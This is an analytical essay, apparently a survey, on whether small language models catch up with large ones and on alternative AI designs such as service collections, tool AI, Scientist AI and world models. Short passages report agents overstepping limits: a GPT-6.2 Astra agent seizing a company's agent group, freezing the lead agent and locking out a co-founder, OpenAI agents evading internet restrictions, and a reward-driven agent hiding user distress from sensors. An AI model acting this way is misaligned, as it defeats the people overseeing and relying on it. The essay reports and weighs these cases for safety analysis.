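A small general model can often do what a large one did two years earlier, at a much lower price. It seldom matches the best large models of its own time except on narrow or easy work, and developers often need a large model to train it. "Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop.

### Newer small models and older large ones

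In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that adding compute has become an unreliable way to improve AI. Her main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. (Aya comes from Cohere, where Hooker used to lead the research laboratory.)

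Hooker (2024) had made the same argument a year earlier in an essay on AI regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She tracked scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Within two years, the average score of each day's best model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2%. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. She credits cleaner data, training on instructions and human preferences, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and tools for looking things up. Most of these add little training compute.

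The examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to quality. They are weaker evidence about compute, because developers trained the newer models on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama therefore had about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, and it also benefited from newer methods.

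The leaderboard comparison is also weak because it sets the best small model against every large one. If 100 small models averaged 60 and 100 large ones averaged 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best small model would score about 85 and beat roughly 93% of the large ones, despite the ten-point gap in averages. As people submit more small models, the best score tends to rise by chance alone.

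A fairer comparison gives models of different sizes the same questions and counts how often the small ones do better. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) did this with 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Models with up to 10 billion parameters systematically beat those with 70 billion or more on 115 problems, or 7.7%, but had no such advantage on the rest. On those 115 problems, the small models were right 66.1% of the time and the large ones 41.5%, though choosing the problems after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. The pattern also held within families of models, so differences in design don't explain it.

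Hooker's essay explains well what the extra parameters do. Training minimises a model's average error, so the model learns common patterns first and needs more capacity or more training for rare ones. Greatly enlarging a model improves it most on these rare cases. Hooker considers this a very inefficient way to learn a small fraction of the data. I agree, but some people depend on that fraction, such as a patient with an unusual disease or a speaker of a language with little text online. Two models with similar average scores may serve these people very differently.

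Events since 2025 support only part of Hooker's argument. Kaplan says better algorithms now matter more than compute for growth in capability, but OpenAI's faster progress in pre-training in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the slow death of scaling. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach, who follows AI spending for his own investments, thought Hooker might be right about the technical limits but considered the timing treacherous. That still seems reasonable.

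### Can a small budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that rich developers will lose most of their advantage. Their argument is the one about loss that Fogelson and colleagues later extended to other measures. A "meek" developer always has $1,000 for training, while a rich one starts with $1,000 and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both train on the same kind of text, and the best loss they can reach with compute $C$ is

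$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Both also benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year here) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the rich one's 14-fold. After $t$ years the difference between their losses is

$$\Delta L(t) = 1070\,C_0^{-0.155}\left[3.92^{-0.155t} - (3.92 \times 3.57)^{-0.155t}\right]$$

where $C_0$ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap opens because the second term in the brackets shrinks faster than the first. It closes again because both terms approach zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the gap peaks:

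$$t^* = \frac{1}{0.155 \ln 3.57}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(3.92 \times 3.57)}{\ln 3.92}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

| Years | Rich developer's compute relative to the meek one's | Meek developer's reducible loss | Rich developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

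The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not how long it takes to peak, measured from when that budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000, that was 2017. GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and for a budget of that size the gap peaks in the early to mid-2020s.

The paper's own test suggests that a gap of 0.09 is not negligible. The test measures how many tokens of human text an ideal observer, who knows the probability each model assigns to each token, needs to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. That number is about $2.65/\Delta L$, which gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. It has to rise for the argument to hold, and it does, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. (A human reader would need far more.) The gap also grows instead of shrinking when measured as a ratio. The meek developer's reducible loss is twice the rich one's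 at the peak and seven times as large after ten years. The ratio may matter more than the difference for work in which errors accumulate.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of 0.057 from the earlier OpenAI scaling law, the peak comes after about nine years instead of three. The model also assumes that both developers get every new algorithm at the same time and benefit from it equally.

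Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge a more serious limit. They attribute the convergence to models approaching a fixed target, human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the target, because a model can learn things from them that no human text contains, and the three researchers say they are uncertain whether their argument still applies. Tiny differences in loss can also hide large differences in ability. For instance, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. These caveats matter a lot now because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the progress since GPT-4o.

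Their data are mixed. When they sorted models by number of parameters, the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, seemed constant or growing. That is compatible with their prediction that the gap for 7-billion-parameter models would peak around 2027. When they sorted by price, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best overall.

Falling prices help buyers on a fixed budget catch up with the largest models. *Meek Models* adopts an estimate that the lowest price for a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold each year. A fixed budget for running models therefore pays for a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Because the compute for a well-balanced training run grows with the square of model size, this is like an 81-fold annual increase in training compute, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. But buyers can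 only catch up with models that someone else has already paid to train.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The same three researchers soon helped to undermine one of their assumptions, that better algorithms help a small budget as much as a large one. The factor of 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2.8 figure with two other yearly rates, a threefold gain from a study of prices and a fourfold gain guessed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three estimates are close, but none of them shows whether small developers benefit as much as large ones.

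In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with modern improvements removed to measure how much compute each one saved. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Combined savings were also smaller than the product of the individual savings.

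They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale:

| Comparison | Compute an LSTM needs relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Reaching an easy target loss | 8 times |
| Reaching a harder target loss | 29 times |
| At the compute levels of 2017 | About 77 times |

Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the improvements studied multiply to a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data contributes another 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both benefit developers with a lot of compute much more than those with little.

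For developers with little compute, the paper estimates the total gain over those 11 years at less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improve at that rate and the rich developer's still improve 2.8-fold a year, the gap peaks at 0.37 after 4.3 years. After ten years it is still 0.25, larger than it ever gets in the original model.

This calculation is only a rough illustration, since $1,000 buys more compute than the small experiments used. It also extrapolates very far, because the largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters. Small developers already have the transformer, so their prospects now depend on whether the next big improvement also needs scale, which we can't know from the past.

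### Distillation, mixtures of experts and routing

Developers have several ways to come close to a large model's quality with less computation per answer, but all of these methods require a large model at some stage.

In distillation, the small model (the student) can learn from the written answers of the large one (the teacher) or from its probabilities, which contain more information. If a medical text reads "the patient has a", the next word in the text is whichever one the writer chose. A teacher might give "fever" 40%, "cough" 25% and "rash" 10%, so the student learns about all three at once. Training then minimises

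$$\sum_w p_T(w)\,\ln\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

where $p_T(w)$ and $p_S(w)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the word $w$. The sum is zero only when the two agree completely.

Once trained, a student model runs without its teacher. One teacher can train many students, which spreads the cost of building it. But if companies stopped training better teachers, this source of progress for small models would weaken. A student also has less room to store facts, and factual knowledge is where DeepSeek's smaller V4 model fell behind.

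A mixture-of-experts model is itself a large model. In each layer, a small router scores the parallel blocks, called experts, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ represents the current token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Only the $k$ highest-scoring experts do any work.

But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, the combined memory of twenty H100 chips. A busy provider can share those chips among thousands of users, but a clinic with one graphics card can't run the model. The experts also don't generally correspond to subjects, so a law firm can't extract a legal expert and run it separately.

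Routing between models works on whole requests. A program might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. In a cascade, the small model always answers first and a check decides whether to pass the question on. If the small model costs $c_s$ per request, the large one $c_L$, and a share $p$ of requests goes on to the large model, the average cost without the check is

$$c_s + p\,c_L$$

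Suppose a small model handles every request first and a fifth are then passed to a large model. If the small model costs a twentieth as much per request, the total is a quarter of the cost of using the large model for everything. But it is hard to tell when the small model is wrong. If it gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a check catches 150 of those errors, the other 50 wrong answers reach users, however good the large model is. Routing therefore suits work such as programming, where tests catch many mistakes automatically.

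Speculative sampling divides the work in a similar way, token by token. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces those it rejects. This speeds up the large model because the two agree on most tokens. *Meek Models* predicts that developers will use this technique more as models of different sizes become more alike.

### Small models in agents

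*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at Nvidia, argues that agents should use small models for most of their work. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user.

The argument is that an agent's software divides a job into steps, most of which are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the fields that a search tool requires. Developers write long prompts to restrict a general model to one such step, so a small model fine-tuned for that step should do as well. It needs to produce only one output format, and it may break that format less often. Developers can take the training examples from the agent's own records. The paper says that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Developers would still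 use large models for open conversation and general reasoning.

The evidence that small models are good enough comes from seven families of models, including these:

| Small model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | Matches 30-billion models on common sense and coding, about 15 times faster |
| SmolLM2 (up to 1.7 billion) | Matches 70-billion models from two years earlier |
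| Nemotron-H (2 to 9 billion) | Matches 30-billion models on following instructions and coding |
| xLAM-2-8B | Beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools |

Most of these results come from the models' developers and test one skill at a time, so they don't show that an agent built from small models can finish a whole job. The SmolLM2 result compares models from different years, as Hooker's examples do. The paper raises the objection that, within one generation, larger models understand language better. The best support for its position comes from the fine-tuning studies, in which a tuned 3-billion-parameter model recognised ambiguous search queries much better than GPT-4o.

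Two of the seven families, Nemotron-H and Hymba, are Nvidia's own, and the paper also recommends Nvidia software for running small models. The researchers state in a footnote that the views are theirs and not necessarily their employer's. Nvidia's commercial interest is unclear because it sells chips for both data centres and home computers. Cheaper agents might reduce demand for its most expensive products or lead people to run many more agents. A buyer should discount the benchmark claims somewhat, but the argument about narrow steps doesn't depend on who makes it.

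The choice between a small and a large model often comes down to the cost of checking. Take a job of 50 calls, and suppose that a small model makes a fatal mistake in 2% of calls and a large one in 1%:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| Chance of finishing the job | 36% | 61% |
| Cost per finished job if checking is free | $0.14 | $1.65 |
| Cost per finished job if checking each attempt costs $5 | $13.87 | $9.92 |

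If software can check the result, the small model is about twelve times cheaper, even though it usually fails. If a person has to spend a few minutes on each attempt, the large model is cheaper, because its price is small compared with the cost of the person's time. The numbers are invented, but they show why a twentyfold difference in price per call isn't enough to tell which model is cheaper to use.

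The computer scientist Colin Raffel suspects in *When will language models be good enough?* that people often pay for ability they don't need. He describes a task for which a weaker model with proper tools would have done better than a stronger one that built its own debugging framework. He also asks why a model that supplies a taco recipe should be able to solve open problems in mathematics. Most requests are probably closer in difficulty to the recipe, but a company that can't tell in advance which ones are hard may still prefer to send them all to the stronger model.

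### Open-weight models and their size

People often cite the progress of open-weight models as evidence that small models are catching up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's previous estimate of three months and 7 points.

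Four months may understate how far open-weight models lag. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap corresponds to about seven months of progress. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. The lag in months counts back to the first closed model with the same score, while the lag in points compares open-weight models with the best closed model available. In June, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

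The lag also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture. A lag of this length may not matter for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

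But these models are large. According to Tunguz, an investor, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, both more than Erdil's estimate for GPT-4. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Erdil found in 2024 that frontier models had become smaller, but he did not expect the trend to last, and it has clearly reversed among open-weight models. The progress of these models shows that developers other than the leading American companies can train large models.

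Small and large models have improved at the same time. Scientific American, reporting on Stanford's AI Index, noted that companies were releasing very capable small models while the compute used for each leading model doubled every five months. Some of the fall in prices comes from competing companies accepting lower margins, which makes small models look cheaper to run than they are. To limit this effect, the price study quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looked only at open models. It also removed the fall in hardware prices, and found that algorithms alone made a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a buyer could expect technical progress to cut prices about fourfold a year, less than half the ninefold rate in *Meek Models*. Even at that rate, work that costs $1,000 a month today would cost about $60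 in two years, if the buyer is content with today's quality.

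## What other designs have been proposed, and why?

Some researchers want other designs because they consider general agents, which choose their own actions to pursue a goal, too dangerous to build. Others think scaled-up language models will never be capable enough. These motives can conflict, because a system that learns by acting in the world may become both more capable and harder to control. Still others propose keeping today's designs and scaling them up more slowly.

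### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general agent. According to LessWrong, a service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops, while an agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals, and his main example is translation. A translation system may need a lot of knowledge about chemistry or history to get a text right, but it only turns one text into another. If developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, the training penalizes any computation it uses for something else.

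Some services would develop other services. They would interpret a customer's request, suggest designs, build and test a system, and learn from reports of its use. The finished system wouldn't rewrite itself, so people could test it thoroughly before release. In cancer research, for instance, separate systems would model cells, plan experiments and check one another's plans for flaws, instead of a single machine being told to cure cancer. Regulators would keep their existing legal oversight.

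Companies now sell AI as services such as translation and coding, but one general model often provides many of them. Developers can also turn that model into an agent by giving it tools and calling it repeatedly. Drexler himself wrote that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it.

He also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a related account from November 2026, although the systems in it were already agents. At a company developing a security product, a content filter stopped the lead agent from working. A GPT-6.2 Astra agent then took over the company's group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main interface.

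### Tool AI

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes an early description of tool AI by Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre turns this idea into a policy in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would forbid any system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two would be more useful but would need much more careful management.

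Aguirre also wants a guarantee for any system that acts on its own, with a numerical estimate of its chance of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. Mathematical proof might provide this, for example by showing that a person can always switch the system off. At present, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

Aguirre proposes restricting scaling directly, through international limits on the computation that goes into a model and on how fast the model runs. Governments could check compliance through the few companies that make advanced chips. A fixed limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. If they make training 2.8 times more efficient each year, the compute allowed today would achieve about 170 times as much in five years. Aguirre accepts that the limit might have to be lowered.

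He also accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls a real drawback, but he argues that humanity can wait for the benefits and can't undo a catastrophe. Bengio similarly says in Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth it if AI also created deadly bioweapons. People who are dying now might reasonably disagree, and whether the delay is justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is.

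Many of the tools Aguirre wants already exist. AlphaFold and AI weather models, for example, are extremely good at one job and don't act on their own. But the leading developers are also working towards the combination he wants to forbid.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a very intelligent system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and a second part would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. As with TabPFN, each answer would be an average over possible explanations, weighted by how probable each one is.

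Suppose a drug has made some patients ill. Based on the data, there is a 70% chance that one batch was contaminated and a 30% chance that the drug reacts badly with another medicine. The next patient's risk is 5% if contamination was the cause and 60% if the reaction was. A system that used only the likelier theory would report a 5% risk, while one that averaged both theories, weighted by their probabilities, would report 21.5% and so be much more cautious.

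Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, describe agency as depending on what a system can do in the world, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to limit the first two and increase the third. However, even a prediction can affect the world. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose may persuade supporters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict what would happen if its answer had no influence.

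Scientists could use such a system to form hypotheses and plan experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio hopes that the same approach will eventually help people design safe agents.

Choosing the limit would be difficult. If a company allows actions with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and its agents take a million actions a day, the guardrail could let through 100 harmful actions daily while working as designed. The limit would have to account for the number of actions and the severity of the harm.

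Bengio and colleagues argue that more compute should make Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more compute brings the system closer to it. If they are right, this is a reason to scale up a different kind of model. But the guarantee holds only as compute grows without limit. A system with finite compute would only approximate the correct probabilities, and it might be most wrong about rare and dangerous actions, where there is the least data.

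Scientist AI would also be easy to misuse. Someone could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, follow the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps, which would turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose security measures and laws against this, and Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a technical solution alone would not be enough.

Booth's *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) reported the launch of LawZero in June 2025. Thirteen months later, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a predictor that is honest and has no goals of its own. This advances the theory, but there seems to be no public comparison of a working Scientist AI with a frontier model.

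### Would people choose agents anyway?

The main objection to all three safety proposals is that agents are more useful. Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If human review takes a share $h$ of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. If review takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most moves themselves and later picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

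The technical reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This is true if the agent has learned when to do nothing, but it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools, since an agent's ability to act also makes its mistakes dangerous.

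The market has so far supported Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the development of agents to customer demand, and Bengio himself calls the pressure to automate work "irresistible". According to thezvi, purchases through AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, though from a tiny base.

Drexler replies that competition favours handing over decisions only where speed matters, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions leave time for thought, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Chess may be a misleading example because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a person who overrules the program only adds errors. A government choosing between economic growth and clean air has to decide what it wants, and a program can't correct that choice.

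Most work lies between these cases. A company that asks an agent to write software has already set the goal and mainly wants to avoid checking every step. I doubt Drexler's argument would persuade it to use a tool instead. Bengio and colleagues have a better answer for such a company, because their guardrail would let it keep its agent. But they see global coordination as the only way to stop the race towards more powerful agents, and they hope it will be easier to achieve if people can get most of the benefits more safely.

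### World models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as a large language model gets from text. By that age, a child knows what happens when a cup falls off a table. LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another, an argument that applies the formula for a job with many steps, $(1-e)^n$, to tokens.

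In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a model that learns to predict the consequences of actions. Predicting every pixel of a video would be wasteful, since nobody needs to know how each leaf on a tree will move. The model therefore converts what it sees into a more abstract representation and predicts only that. In training, it minimises the distance

$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

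where $x$ is the scene before an action $a$, $y$ is the scene afterwards, $E$ produces the representation and $P$ predicts how it changes. To plan, the model tries out actions in its own predictions and picks those that bring it closest to a goal. Training needs a safeguard, because $E$ could make the distance zero by giving every scene the same representation.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is probably the best-known result of LeCun's design. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. That is impressive for so little robot data, but far from reliable. A million hours of video is still a very large dataset, so the design is more an alternative to language modelling than to scaling.

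Results from 2026 count against his argument about errors. According to thezvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof used. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of a correct proof would be about 3 in 100 million. The formula fails here because a model can find and correct its mistakes, particularly with a reliable checker.

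The proof has no bearing on falling cups. METR measured much shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight and for making coffee, which suggests that LeCun has identified a real weakness, although METR took those measurements on older models.

### Neurosymbolic systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks don't reliably learn general rules. He illustrated this in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) with a network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it also ends its copies of odd numbers in 0, because it has never had to produce a 1 there. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the number.

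Marcus recommends neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as the variables in algebra or the rules in a computer program. One example is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), in which a symbolic program derives everything that follows from a geometry problem's assumptions. If this doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the program runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the previous best program and an average of about 26 for gold medallists.

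A year and a half later, Gemini Deep Think reached gold medal level without a symbolic program to check its reasoning. This was strong evidence against the view that such mathematics requires built-in symbols. But the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis relied on Lean, which is entirely symbolic, and its 17.4 million lines would be impractical to check by hand.

Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on how broadly one defines "neurosymbolic". He counts a language model that runs computer code as neurosymbolic, which would include most of the best systems of 2026. That definition is fair, but it also covers large language models that learned to run code through more training. The narrower claim, that researchers must build symbols into the model itself, has much less support.

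### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the best human data will soon run out, and that a model trained to imitate people can't get far beyond what people already know. For example, a model trained on the writings of an earlier century would have absorbed that century's mistakes about physics, and only experiments could correct them.

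"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes agents that learn continuously from the results of their actions over months or years. Their reward would come from measurable effects instead of human ratings. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a tutor from exam results. The paper's best recent example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

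Much of what has happened since fits their diagnosis. Reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pre-training loss, and progress has been fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. However, OpenAI's pre-training also improved unusually fast in 2026, so there was still more to learn from existing data. Today's models also do most of their learning before release, in separate exercises rather than through years of continuous experience.

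Of the proposals for greater capability, this one conflicts most directly with Scientist AI. An assistant that is rewarded when a user's heart rate falls has a goal in the world and a reason to influence the user. Silver and Sutton admit that people would have fewer chances to intervene in such agents' actions. They hope the agents could learn from signs of human distress and adjust their rewards, but an agent could also learn to hide the distress from its sensors.

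### Slowing the growth

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on the same theme, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. The news agency ANI reported that he asks for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

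Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and the Associated Press quoted President Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Others think Amodei's plans don't go far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz describes critics who accuse Anthropic of planning to hand over power to superintelligent AI, and he himself thinks the company has no plan.

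Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, none of which limits how fast a company trains its models. OpenAI paused training its latest models that month, but only because its own agents had got around internet restrictions. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and trained an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

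Even a strict limit on training compute would slow progress less than it seems, because algorithms would keep improving. This table assumes that they make compute 2.8 times more effective each year and measures progress by the logarithm of effective compute:

| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Pace relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, as now | 14-fold a year | 100% |
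| 2.2-fold a year | 6.3-fold a year | 70% |
| None | 2.8-fold a year | 39% |

The actual slowdown could be larger, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. But a limit that covered only final training runs would not restrict the compute they use for experiments.

Companies also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI proposed pre-training loss when it published its figures in November. But each company tests on different text, and a limit on loss would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. If companies had agreed in 2024 not to go below GPT-4o's loss of 0.904, OpenAI could still have trained o1, and o3 would have been only 0.002 below the limit.
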